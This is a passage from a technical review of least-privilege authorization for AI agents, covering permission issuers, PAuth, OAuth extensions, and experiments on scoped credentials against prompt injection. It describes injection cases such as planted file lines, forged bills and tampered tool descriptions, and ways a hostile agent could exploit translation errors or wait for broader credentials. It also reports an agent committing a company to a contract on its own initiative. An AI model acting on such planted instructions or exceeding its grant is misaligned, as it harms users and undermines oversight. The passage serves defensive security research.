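|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ASTRA | 0.93 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 2 | ASTRA | 0.89 | 0.82 | 67% |
| 3 | ASTRA | 0.81 | 0.57 | 19% |
| 1 | Toucan | 0.84 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2 | Toucan | 0.79 | 0.88 | 77% |
| 3 | Toucan | 0.80 | 0.86 | 64% |

The estimate for three tools in ASTRA is close to what the team found. When they combined the decisions for each task, the under-granting rate reached 0.78, so only 22% of tasks got every permission they needed. An issuer that under-grants this often isn't usable unless the agent can ask again.

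The gap between the datasets may be because Toucan's tasks often read like a list of actions, each corresponding to one tool, while ASTRA's tasks only imply what has to happen, which is closer to how people talk to an assistant. Judging each tool in isolation probably makes implied steps even harder to identify. If a user asks the agent to comment on last week's outage report, it may first need a tool that lists reports, even though the user didn't mention listing them.

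Over-granting grew more slowly. The published figures imply that about half of the simulated requests were wrong, and that the model approved roughly 7% of the wrong ones for single-tool tasks and 13% for three-tool tasks. But El Helou and colleagues chose the tools in the wrong requests at random. A hostile agent would ask for the tool that sounds most relevant, and they leave testing that case to future work.

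### Stronger models and special training

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* suggests that models newer than GPT-4o still have this problem. It introduces AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic tasks for coding agents. For each task, a model sees the instruction and the computer environment and must list which files the agent may read, change or run. Human reviewers checked the reference answers, and automatic tests show whether the task still works under the model's policy and whether an attack succeeds.

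Frontier models often left out permissions that the task needed and, on the same benchmark, granted others that were unnecessary or sensitive. Because they made both kinds of mistake, adjusting a threshold to make them stricter or more lenient wouldn't be enough to fix the problem. Giving the models more time to reason didn't fix it either, since each became more consistent in its own kind of mistake, some granting too many permissions and others too few.

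*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (August 2026) describes results from FORTIS, a benchmark that tests whether agents choose the least powerful skill that will do a job. According to the paper, the results showed substantial over-privilege across ten frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The AuthBench paper attributes models' permission errors to making them find every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one in a single step. In the method it proposes, the model first simulates the task from start to finish and lists everything it might access, then checks whether each entry is necessary. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and lowered the success rate of attacks on every model tested.

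Training a model specifically to work out permissions also helps. *From Procedures to Permissions* built its training data from "skills", which are packages of written instructions that tell an agent how to do a certain kind of work. Because a skill specifies which tools and files each step uses, it indicates what permissions a helper would need for that step. A model turned the skills into tasks with step-by-step procedures, carried out the tasks by delegating steps to helpers, and set each helper's permissions from the procedure. In a second pass, a model acting as judge kept 2,871 of the 4,413 runs. The training data left out the procedures, so the trained model had to work out the permissions from the task alone.

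After training, precision for Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, rose from 59.9% to 73.3% on tools and from 35.4% to 59.5% on files and folders. The share of tasks completed also rose, from 45.0% to 56.6%, even though the permissions were tighter. About two in five of the file permissions that the trained model granted were still unnecessary.

After training, a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family reached 43.9% on files, better than the untrained 35-billion-parameter model. On tools it reached 57.3%, slightly below that model. Two other training sets, which teach collaboration and tool use but not permissions, lowered both models' precision. The main agent in these tests sets its helpers' permissions, so it isn't a trusted issuer in the sense used here, but it has to make the same judgement. The results fit Noyan's finding that a small model with the right examples can compete with a larger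 one, and they suggest that practice at completing tasks doesn't teach a model to grant access sparingly.

### Letting a model write the rules

A company can also use a model once, to write fixed rules that a policy engine applies to every task. A person can read and test these rules before they take effect, and nothing in a later task description can change them. But if the reviewer misses a mistake, the policy engine will apply it to every later task.

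*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) measured how often this goes wrong. The study had Claude translate 372 access rules from ordinary English into Rego, the language of the widely used policy engine Open Policy Agent. In the baseline, Claude got a single prompt with the English rule and a few instructions. In the proposed system, Claude first broke each rule into parts (who may do what, to which resource, under what conditions). Software then checked the parts against the company's vocabulary and sent faulty code back for correction up to three times.

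The baseline produced code for only 77 of the 372 rules. All of that code compiled, meaning the policy engine accepted it as valid, but some of it didn't match the English rules. Eight of the 77 rules were prohibitions, and the baseline got five of them wrong. The study reports this as a 62.5% error rate, which is very rough because it's based on so few cases.

The faulty code typically only set the default answer to "refuse", which blocks an action unless another rule allows it. Suppose one rule lets clinical staff change prescriptions and another forbids nurses to do so. If the code translates the second rule only as a default refusal, the first rule overrides it and nurses can change prescriptions. A working prohibition needs an explicit "deny" rule. Role ceilings and forbidden combinations are both prohibitions, so an issuer whose rules came from a single prompt could lack limits that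 its owners believe they have set.

Other errors made rules too broad. The baseline dropped the condition from three of five ownership rules, such as those that let people see only their own records, and from four of nine rules that depended on an item's status, such as "pending". Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy also describe translations that turn a permission for "the assigned nurse" into one for any nurse.

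Their own system got seven of the eight prohibitions right, and all of the ownership and status conditions. Its software looks specifically for missing ownership and status conditions, so those perfect scores partly reflect testing for the errors it was built to catch. The system produced code that passed every check for 50.3% of all 372 rules, compared with 15.3% for the baseline. Much of that gap exists because the baseline often produced no code. On the 77 rules that both attempted, the figures were 90.9% and 74.0%.

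Passing the checks also doesn't prove that a rule means what its author intended. The system generates its tests from the parts it extracted from the English sentence, so if it misreads the sentence, the tests can contain the same misreading. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to separate test generation from extraction, and recommend that people review the rules wherever security is critical.

### Can a weak issuer serve a strong agent?

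In AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they may be working against their overseers, a weaker trusted model often has to supervise a stronger untrusted one. The usual worry is that the stronger model will do something the weaker one doesn't understand. Noyan argues from the classifier's success that an issuer avoids this problem, because it judges the user's request and not the agent's behaviour. Summarising a repository's issues takes the same two permissions however capable the agent is, so the issuer doesn't have to improve when the agent does.

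The argument holds for refusals. If the issuer withholds a credential and the service checks every call, the agent can't use a permission it doesn't have, however cleverly it plans. Noyan is also careful to say that the claim doesn't extend to supervisors that have to evaluate an agent's output.

But the experiment doesn't test the claim, because no agent, weak or strong, ran in it. Noyan compared issuers on a fixed set of honest descriptions. An attacker who can alter the description raises a separate problem.

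The weakest premise is that the request determines the permissions. Zhou and Zhang argue that they depend on the plan the agent chooses. In their example, a user asks an assistant to prepare a report from approved records and send it to someone. The assistant can process the records on its own machine or disclose them to an outside service, and the request is the same either way. Parkinson and colleagues add that the access a task requires can change as the agent discovers new subgoals. A stronger agent may well find a way to do the task that nobody considered when labelling the training data, and a classifier trained on those labels would refuse the permissions it needs.

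An issuer could judge the plan instead, as MiniScope does. When Zhu and colleagues had language models choose the scopes in place of MiniScope's fixed rule, proprietary models found the best set in 70–83% of cases and open ones in 20–34%. The comparison favours MiniScope, since the researchers define the best set by the same rule that it applies. Once the plan is known, there is little reason to use a model for this step. But the agent writes the plan, so the issuer is again relying on the agent's work, and an agent that plans to do too much will get the scopes for it unless the user objects.

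The issuer could instead plan the task itself, as the two-step method in the AuthBench paper does by simulating the work in advance. This keeps the agent out of the decision, but the issuer must then predict how someone would carry out the task. A weak issuer will miss more of what a difficult task involves than a strong one, which brings back the capability gap that Noyan hoped to avoid.

People also give stronger agents bigger tasks, so an issuer that stays the same can't be expected to keep its error rate as the agent improves. Noyan's classifier reads at most 256 tokens of a task description, perhaps 200 words, and chooses among 15 permissions. El Helou and colleagues counted 90 tools in GitHub's MCP server alone, and their matcher was already failing on tasks that needed three tools.

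## Should a grant name a kind of action or the exact action?

A grant should name the exact action when the action is hard to undo and the task fixes its details, as with most payments. When an agent has to explore before it knows what it needs, a grant for a kind of action is usually the most specific one anyone can write. The hardest cases lie in between, where the user's instruction settles the details but nobody knows them until the task is under way. For these cases, *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, a system in which each service determines from the written task exactly which calls to accept.

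### What permission to "transfer" leaves out

Sharma and colleagues split a call into an operator (the kind of action) and its operands (the details). In "transfer $100 to Bob", the operator is "transfer" and the operands are the amount and the recipient. An OAuth scope covers only the operator. A user who wants an agent to pay Bob $100 must therefore let it make transfers in general or abandon the task. The bank never learns the intended amount or recipient, or that the user wanted only one payment.

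An attacker can exploit a grant that names only a kind of action without using any forbidden tool. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a bill, while a planted message supplies a different account number. The agent calls the same payment tool with the same amount, so a check on the tool alone lets the payment through.

A bank could offer finer scopes, such as "transfer up to $500", but every extra detail multiplies the number of scopes. A bank that distinguished 1,000 payees and ten bands of amounts would need 10,000 scopes for transfers alone. Some values also don't exist yet when the user approves the task. If the user says "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account", the amount depends on the Citi balance, which Chase doesn't have.

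### Rich Authorization Requests

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) extends OAuth so that an app can request permission for a specific action, such as transferring 45 euros to one named merchant. The app sends an object with named fields instead of a scope label. For a payment, these fields include the currency, the amount, and the payee's name and account number. The authorisation server shows the details to the user and passes the approved version to the service, and the server and service enforce it together.

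The server can also add details that the app left out. For example, an app might request access to account data without naming any accounts, and the user then picks them during approval. This suits an untrusted agent because the agent doesn't choose which accounts it can access.

If an object's fields list "read" and "write" alongside "contacts" and "photos", the object permits all four combinations. An issuer that wants an agent to read contacts and write photos, and nothing else, has to use two objects.

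*Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a set of European payment rules, already requires banks to tie a customer's approval to the exact payment. The code that confirms the approval must be specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either one invalidates the code. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the named payees.

With rich requests, each service defines what its own fields mean, so the standard provides no general way to tell whether one request is narrower than another. An issuer that wants to keep grants within a role ceiling therefore needs separate code for each type of request. The standard also gives apps no way to look up which fields a service accepts or to recover when the approved details turn out to be insufficient.

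*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft from the OAuth working group, tries to fill both gaps. When a service refuses a call, it can return the authorization details the call needs, and the app uses them to request a new token. In one example, a token for recurring debits of up to $100 permits a debit of $80, so an approved amount can be a maximum if the service defines it that way.

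None of this helps with the Citi payment, because the amount must be a plain number when the user approves it. The agent would have to read the balance, request permission to pay $100, and wait while the user checks that $100 is a quarter of the balance. Sharma and colleagues argue that rich requests therefore amount to confirming every call, and that users who face constant confirmations switch on automatic approval. Their criticism is fair whenever one call depends on the result of another, but it is too sweeping for tasks whose details are already known, since one request can hold several objects for the user to approve together.

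### How a service works out the exact call

PAuth lets the user approve the formula instead of the number. The user signs the written task, and the agent's software sends it to the services. Each service does the issuer's job for its own tools and checks every call against the task, so there is no separate issuer.

Chase first has a language model translate the task into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts the part of the program that determines calls to Chase, which Sharma and colleagues call a slice. For the Citi payment, the slice is in effect:

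Chase.transfer(from = user's account, to = Citi, amount = Citi balance ÷ 4)

Chase uses the slice as a rule for checking the agent's calls and never runs the program. If the user had added "if the balance is over $1,000", the slice would include that condition too.

Chase still needs a balance it can trust, since the agent might invent one. When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns an "envelope" containing the balance ($400), a record of the call that produced it, and Citi's digital signature. The agent attaches the envelope to its payment request. Chase checks the signature, works out for itself that 400 ÷ 4 = 100, and compares this with the request.

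A payment of $100 to Citi goes through. If the amount is $101 or the recipient is anyone else, the payment doesn't match the rule, so Chase asks the user about that specific payment. The table compares this with other ways of granting the same payment.

| What the grant names | $100 to Citi | $101 to Citi | $100 to someone else | When the user can approve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any transfer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Before the task starts |
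| Transfers to Citi of up to $500 | Allowed | Allowed | Refused | Before the task starts |
| A transfer of exactly $100 to Citi | Allowed | Refused | Refused | After the agent reads the balance |
| A quarter of the Citi balance, paid to Citi (PAuth) | Allowed | Chase asks the user | Chase asks the user | Before the task starts |

Some details come from sources that no service can verify. If the task is to email "the third address in my contacts file", the mail service's slice contains a placeholder that matches nothing, so the service prompts the user. The agent can avoid this interruption by looking up the address first and adding it, highlighted, to the task text for the user to confirm and sign.

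ToolFence is less strict about such values. A model turns the user's request into rules about where each value may come from, and a fixed program checks every call against them. A payment goes through without a prompt if the account number comes from the bill, but not if it comes from another source. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule to let a web page supply the text of an email but not its recipient. These rules save the user some prompts, but anyone who can edit the bill can redirect the payment.

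### Results on 100 tasks

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on their benchmark, AuthBench, which is unrelated to the file-permission benchmark of the same name. It combines 95 tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, with five new shopping tasks. The tasks cover banking, Slack, office work, travel and shopping, and 44 of the 100 need at least three tool calls. They also wrote 634 adversarial calls designed to change an important detail, use a tool the task didn't need, or skip a condition.

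Many of the AgentDojo tasks leave something out or refer the agent to a file or message, so the team wrote fully specified versions. With these, all 100 tasks ran without needing the user's approval, and PAuth blocked all 634 adversarial calls. With the original wording, PAuth still blocked every adversarial call, but 29 of the 100 tasks needed the user's approval.

"Blocked" here means that the service asks the user to approve the call, because PAuth never refuses one outright. A user who approves these requests without reading them would undo the protection.

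The rewritten tasks also leave less for the agent to do. In one original task, the agent must invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels", with the details in a message from Bob to Alice. The rewritten task includes her name, her email address and the two channels. Someone has already read the message and decided which channels are necessary, which is much of what the user wanted the agent to do. The 71% figure is therefore a better guide to how PAuth would handle requests as people write them, and even that may be too high, since benchmark tasks tend to be tidier than real ones.

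The perfect scores also call for some caution. With no failures in 100 tasks, the true failure rate on similar tasks could be as high as about 3%. The adversarial calls were a fairly easy test, because a rule that allows only a $100 payment to Citi will always reject one for $101. They mainly confirm that the model's translations didn't produce loose rules. Two of the researchers also read the slices for all 100 tasks and found no mistakes. GPT-4.1 did most of the translating, and three other models got every task right on the subsets they tried.

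### What PAuth takes for granted

Sharma and colleagues assume that the task is unambiguous and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. They point out that OAuth grants an overly broad scope even for "transfer exactly $100 to Bob". This is a good argument against OAuth, but PAuth relies far more on clear wording. An OAuth permission to transfer money works equally well however vaguely the user phrases the task, whereas PAuth must either prompt the user or guess when the task is vague.

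They also assume that the user carefully reviews each task before submitting it. This is in tension with their argument against confirming every call, which is that users stop paying attention. One task written in the user's own words is easier to review than five calls full of unfamiliar numbers. But the assumption is weaker when the agent has rewritten the task to fill in missing details, because a misled agent could fill in the wrong ones.

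Each service must also be able to run a language model. The translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average, depending on the model, and every service pays separately. Operators who don't want to change their website can put it behind a trusted proxy that does the checking, much like Red Hat's credential gateway. Both services in a transaction also have to take part. If Citi doesn't sign its balances, Chase has nothing to check the payment against and has to ask the user.

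The team's software also reduces privacy, because it sends the full text of the task to every connected service. A mail provider, for example, would see payment instructions unrelated to email. Sharma and colleagues consider some disclosure unavoidable, because a service can't check whether an agent is following a task it hasn't seen.

Finally, the model has to translate the task correctly. Fan and colleagues offer some evidence that this can be hard under less favourable conditions. Their system labels each detail of a call by its function (such as recipient or message text) and by where its value came from. When the researchers supplied the correct origins, the system made no mistakes on their diagnostic tests. When software had to infer the labels for 20 real tools, it got the function right 87.1% of the time and the origin right 77.4%. On AgentDojo, the automatic version stopped every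 attack with the three strongest models but completed fewer than half the tasks.

PAuth's signatures remove most of the guesswork about origins, as long as the services take part. PAuth's remaining risk is in misunderstanding the task, which the signatures don't help with.

### When a wrong translation lets a call through

Most translation errors should only cause a needless prompt. Suppose Chase's model misreads "a quarter" as "a fifth". The rule then requires $80, the agent correctly requests $100, and Chase asks the user about a payment they had already approved. If the model can't produce a valid program after two retries, every call needs approval.

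An error lets a wrong call through only if the call matches the wrong rule. Sharma and colleagues consider this extremely unlikely because there are so many account numbers, amounts and dates. But they treat the service's mistake and the agent's call as unrelated, and the two could coincide in several ways.

The agent may make the same mistake as the service, especially if both use similar models. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the user asks the agent to "refund that 10.00 I just got from my friend", and the resulting rule picks the first incoming payment of 10.00 among the ten most recent transactions. If two people had each sent 10.00, the rule might pick the wrong one. An agent that searched the list the same way would then refund the wrong person, and the bank would accept the payment without asking. The envelope would correctly show which account the money came from, but not whether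 that account was the friend's.

The translation could also drop a condition. If the user says to pay only when the balance is over $1,000 and the model omits that condition, a payment of $100 on a balance of $400 still matches the rule. Claude dropped conditions this way when Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy had it write access rules from a single prompt.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that an agent can imitate the services' translation to predict which calls will need approval. A hostile agent could use the same method to search for errors in the translation, then make a call that one of those errors permits.

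The translating model's input is another possible weakness. The model reads tool descriptions from all the connected services, which an untrusted proxy collects and forwards. The user's signature protects the task text, but Sharma and colleagues describe no similar protection for the tool descriptions. An attacker who can alter them may be able to influence the translation, although the paper says nobody can inject a prompt into the model because it has no access to outside data. ToolFence avoids this weakness by having its model read only tool descriptions that the trusted software controls.

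Even a mathematically verified checker can't correct rules that mistranslate what was intended. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a checker with machine-checked proofs that it follows its rules. In the paper's example, an agent may send Alice the public parts of a private report. An early version of the rules required the text to be public but not to come from the report, so a checker that followed them exactly would have let the agent send her any public text.

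Their rules also limit how often an action can happen, which an exact description of the action doesn't do by itself. "Pay Bob $100" normally means once, but a second $100 payment to Bob also matches the description. As Sharma and colleagues describe it, PAuth's check compares conditions and values without counting earlier calls. They leave it to the service to stop an agent from replaying an authorised call in another session. Agenra counts each attempt before the tool runs, so even a failed attempt uses up the allowance. This prevents duplicates when the agent can't tell whether a payment went through, but if the payment did fail, trying again needs new permission. ToolFence also refuses a repeat of the same transfer.

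The envelope can also be authentic but out of date if the Citi balance changes between the reading and the payment. Sharma and colleagues leave this problem to the services, which could lock the balance until the payment is complete.

### When the user leaves the choice to the agent

PAuth can handle "buy the cheapest item under $80", because a service can work out which item that is. It can't handle "buy me some nice running shoes for under $80", because the user leaves the choice to the agent. In that case, either the user has to approve the agent's choice or the grant has to cover a range of purchases.

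AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by agents, lets users approve either an exact purchase or a kind of purchase. If the user is present, they see the exact purchase and sign a "closed" mandate for it. Otherwise, they sign an "open" mandate in advance, which sets constraints on the purchase and is tied to the agent's key. The agent later signs a closed mandate itself, and the merchant checks that the purchase meets the constraints. Any purchase that meets them goes through, even if the product is bad.

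The specification recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the task needs. It also forbids the agent to present another one unless it has received a rejection for the previous one, so that it can't approve several purchases with the same mandate. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. A cautious payment provider would need to keep its own record of which mandates an agent has already used.

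Exact grants are also impractical when an agent is still finding out what the task involves. For such tasks, Zhou and Zhang want the first grant to leave room for exploration while limiting what can follow. They also stress that permission to read a document doesn't imply permission to send it anywhere. For many tasks, a reasonable compromise would be to grant reading by kind, within a limited set of resources, and name each payment, message or deletion exactly. For example, the coding assistant could read all the issues in "webshop" but post only one comment, on the issue the user named.

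### One task and the general rules

Sharma and colleagues distinguish authorising a task from access control. They use "access control" to mean general rules that an administrator writes in advance and that apply to every task. For example, a company might limit its agents to $500 per payment. If a user then tells an agent to pay $100, the agent isn't authorised to pay $499, even though that is under the limit.

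Surapani and colleagues use the terms differently. For them, authorisation is the decision about whether an action is allowed, based on either a general policy or what the user delegated, and access control is the machinery that expresses and enforces that decision. The practical difference between a limit that applies to every task and permission for one task is the same under either vocabulary.

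An organisation needs both kinds of grant, because PAuth enforces whatever task the user signs. If someone tricks a user into signing an instruction to send $5,000 to the wrong account, PAuth will authorise that payment, but a $500 limit would stop it. Agenra also enforces the application's own limit on how often an action can happen. If the user allows two emails and the application allows one, the checker refuses the second email.

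## How much harm does a narrow credential prevent when the agent is misled?

A narrow credential stops nearly all harm outside its scope, however thoroughly an attacker has misled the agent, but very little harm within it. In one controlled test, five small models read planted instructions and then chose 2,054 actions outside their tasks. The service executed 1,649 of them under a broad token and none under a narrow one. An agent with a narrow credential can still do harm by misusing a permission that its task needs or by combining permissions that are harmless separately.

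### Compromise and consequence

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) distinguishes compromise, where the agent chooses an action outside its task, from harmful execution, where the service carries out that action. Tests of agents often count the two as one event. Suppose a user asks for a summary of report.txt, and a line planted in the file leads the agent to request the file's deletion. The agent is already compromised, but whether the file is deleted depends on the credential.

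Let q be the agent's request and I the set of requests that the task allows. Then:

C (compromise) = 1 if q is outside I, and 0 otherwise

H (harmful execution) = C × E, where E = 1 if the service executes q, and 0 otherwise

A credential can change E, and therefore H, but not C. If a test reports only H, a low figure could mean that the model resisted the attack or that the service refused the request. Noyan's attack-surface figures count the permissions removed, and no agent ran, so they measure neither event.

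OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly distinguishes an attempted action from its completed impact. In its example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository that contains a planted instruction to install an unapproved dependency and switch off a security test. The agent is authorized to propose a fix but not to merge one. It may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the change doesn't reach production. OpenAI uses the term "effective blast radius" for the harm still possible once such controls are in force.

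### One request, four set-ups

Comparing two credentials fairly is hard because a language model can respond differently each time it runs. An agent might try to delete a file in the run with the broad token but only read one in the run with the narrow token, which would make the narrow token look better by chance.

Hagverdiyev's solution is paired replay. The agent starts its task and fetches a document containing the planted instruction. The test harness records the agent's next request and submits it unchanged under each set-up, restoring the files, calendars and accounts to their earlier state each time. Any difference in the outcome must then come from the set-up.

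The first of the four set-ups used a broad token, which was signed and tied to the task but didn't limit actions or resources. The second used a scoped token that named the permitted actions and resources. The third added proof that the caller held the matching private key, and the fourth left the decision to Open Policy Agent.

The 128 scenarios covered files, calendars, mail and payments. The attacks aimed to destroy or disclose something, cause an effect outside the system, or gain more authority. Five open models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, ran every scenario ten times.

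| Model | Valid decisions after reading the attack | Out-of-scope choices | Executed under the broad token | Executed under each scoped set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 | 0 |
| Total | 6,374 | 2,054 | 1,649 | 0 |

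The other 405 out-of-scope requests failed even under the broad token. In one case, Llama 3.1 requested a calendar called "project-1", which didn't exist. Counting every refusal under the scoped token as a prevented harm would have given a total of 2,054, about 25% too many.

Some of the attacks show why the scope has to specify resources as well as actions. In one, the task was to read inventory.csv, but planted text told the agent to read payroll.csv instead. Both requests use the same file-reading tool, so a limit on tools alone would have let the agent read the payroll. The scoped token covered only inventory.csv, so the service refused the request for payroll.csv.

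With the scoped set-ups, the service refused none of the 2,463 permitted requests that the agents made after reading the attacks. After each refusal, the agent got one more decision. With the plain scoped token, none of these decisions led to a harmful execution and 86% were safe, though only 54% of Mistral's were. But "safe" includes doing nothing, and Hagverdiyev didn't check the final answers, so we can't tell from the experiment how many tasks the agents finished.

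The zeros are expected because, as Hagverdiyev says, a service that correctly enforces a fixed list of actions and resources should execute nothing outside it. The private-key proof and the policy engine couldn't improve on zero. The more informative figures are how often the agents chose something out of scope and how often the broad token allowed it.

The largest difference between this test and real use is that the researchers supplied the correct scope for every task, while a real issuer has to work it out. Noyan's classifier granted an unneeded permission in roughly a fifth of tasks, and the service would not block a misled agent from using it.

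The models were also small. Hagverdiyev tried the same scenarios on two stronger hosted models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Neither chose an out-of-scope action, in 253 and 234 valid decisions respectively, so the credentials had nothing to contain. The planted instructions were simple, so this result doesn't show that strong models are immune. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a public competition, the Gray Swan IPI Arena, in which all 13 frontier models followed some planted instructions. The attacks succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model, over 272,000 attempts. Even the lowest rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep posting issues or sending emails until one works.

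A stronger agent still couldn't get past the scoped token, but it might find more harmful things to do within its scope.

Hagverdiyev also ran six complete AgentDojo tasks, three in banking and three involving calendar lookups. The attack succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad access and in none of 24 with scoped access. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment because the agent, Llama 3.2 3B, often failed its tasks and, in about a third of the attacked runs, never reached the planted text. Under attack, it completed the task in only 5 of 24 runs with broad access and 6 of 24 with scoped access. Without an attack, it completed only 9 of 24 with either type of access.

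### When a model sets the scope

Other AgentDojo experiments come closer to what an issuer does, because the system isn't given the right answer. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes a "tool filter", in which the model uses the user's task to pick the tools it needs before it reads anything an attacker could have written. This cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%. It worked well mainly because many tasks only required reading, whereas the attacks required writing, such as sending an email.

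The filter didn't make the agent less useful. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the results for 76 of the tasks from the published logs. With the filter, attack success fell from 45.7% to 6.5%, while the share of tasks the agent completed when it wasn't under attack stayed about the same (67.1% before and 69.7% after). These figures are for a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the filter hides tools instead of narrowing a credential.

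Progent checks the arguments of each call as well as the tool. People can write its policies, or a model can write one for each task. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested the model-written policies on AgentDojo's banking tasks with an open model of 26 billion parameters. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. A policy written for one request was sometimes too narrow for the work that request required.

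Muruaga found no successful attacks against Progent when its policies were written by hand, and Progent's developers reported the same result. Progent enforces handwritten and model-written policies in the same way, so the attacks that succeed under model-written policies probably have more to do with how the model sets the limits than with how Progent enforces them.

### Misusing a permission the task needs

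Yu and colleagues traced the 16 attacks that got past the model-written policies. Twelve came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without saying which account to pay. A policy derived from the request couldn't restrict the recipient, so the attacker's account number passed the check. The other four came from refunds, where the agent had to find the recipient in the transaction history. In all 16 cases the agent had the permission it needed to make a payment.

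NOMOS, Yu and colleagues' system, takes its limits from the organisation's written policy instead of the user's request. One of its banking rules allows payments only to people the user has named or the account has already dealt with. In the four tasks where Progent had failed, this rule blocked all 37 attempts to pay the attacker. It also blocked the genuine payment in one of those tasks, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill. A rule strict enough to block payment of a forged bill will also block payment of a genuine one if the issuer cannot tell them apart.

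In 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the rule also let the agent send the money to a payee the account had dealt with before. This didn't help the attacker, but the user hadn't asked for it.

In 17% of *AgentDojo*'s test cases, the tools the task requires are also sufficient for the attack. Restricting the agent's tools can't prevent those attacks without also preventing the task, so any further protection has to come from limits on the details of a call, such as the exact payee.

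An agent can also use a needed permission too often. In one of Hagverdiyev's earlier pilot runs, the agent made the same legitimate payment twice, and the scoped token allowed both. A counter like Agenra's could stop this, but separate counters aren't enough when several agents share a task. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who wants one item and an agent that asks two helpers to buy it. Each helper stays within its limit of one purchase, but the user ends up with two items. Their remedy is a shared record that checks whether the item is still available to buy and reserves it in a single step, so two helpers can't both claim it.

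An agent can do harm within its scope even without an attacker. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to end. The agent tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to make. OpenAI's answer is to require separate approval for a new commitment. That works only if the system can distinguish a renewal from an ordinary payment, and a permission to pay that vendor doesn't make this distinction.

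Expiry also offers limited protection. *AgentDojo* warns that a planted instruction could tell the agent to wait until a later task gives it the tools the attack requires. The first task's credential might expire within minutes, but if the agent continues the same conversation, the instruction will still be in its context when it receives the next credential. To prevent this, the system has to clear the agent's context as well as withdraw its credential.

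### Harmful combinations

The planted-issue attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated worked because the agent could read strangers' issues, read private repositories and open public pull requests. An issuer that evaluated each permission separately could reasonably approve all three.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gave the best-known name to this combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, advises users to avoid tools that combine all three.

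Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a rule for designing agents. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

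In Meta's example, a spam message tells an email assistant to collect the private contents of the inbox and send them to the attacker. Removing any one property stops the attack, but each removal limits the assistant in a different way. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, so it never sees the spam. Without B, it has no private data to leak, but it can't work on a real inbox. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person has to check each draft.

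An agent can also switch between pairs during a session. It might search the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Silverlock's ratchet applies the same idea to credentials by removing outbound routes before it releases sensitive data.

The rule is useful to an issuer because it forbids a broad combination of properties, so the issuer doesn't have to predict a particular attack. But many popular uses of agents involve all three properties. For example, an assistant that reads incoming mail, looks up earlier correspondence and replies has all three.

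Meta recommends human approval or some other reliable check in such cases, but human approval may not be reliable. Willison describes a controlled study of 1,053 paid developers in which only 13.6% refused a harmful action.

An agent can follow the rule and still do harm. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objects that untrusted input (A) and the power to change things (C) can be harmful together, even without private data. For example, an agent that reads issues from strangers and can merge code into a public project could be tricked into adding a back door without ever seeing a secret. If the project counted as a "sensitive system" under B, almost anything worth changing would count too, and an agent could rarely have A and C without B.

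Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and doesn't claim that two properties are always safe. It says the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions. An agent that meets the rule can still hold a token for fifty repositories when it needs only one of them.

### Remembering what the agent has done

When Noyan's issuer grants permissions, it removes one from any forbidden combination. Muruaga proposes letting the agent keep both permissions and refusing the second when the agent tries to use it. This is more flexible because an agent may need to read a confidential document in one session and email a customer in another.

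In Muruaga's system, every tool call passes through a gateway that the model can't alter. The gateway sorts calls into a few action types, such as "read", "write" and "send outside the company", and records which ones the agent has already used. Suppose the pair "read" and "send outside" is forbidden. The agent can read a confidential file, but if it later tries to email an outsider, the gateway blocks the email because the session's history includes the earlier read.

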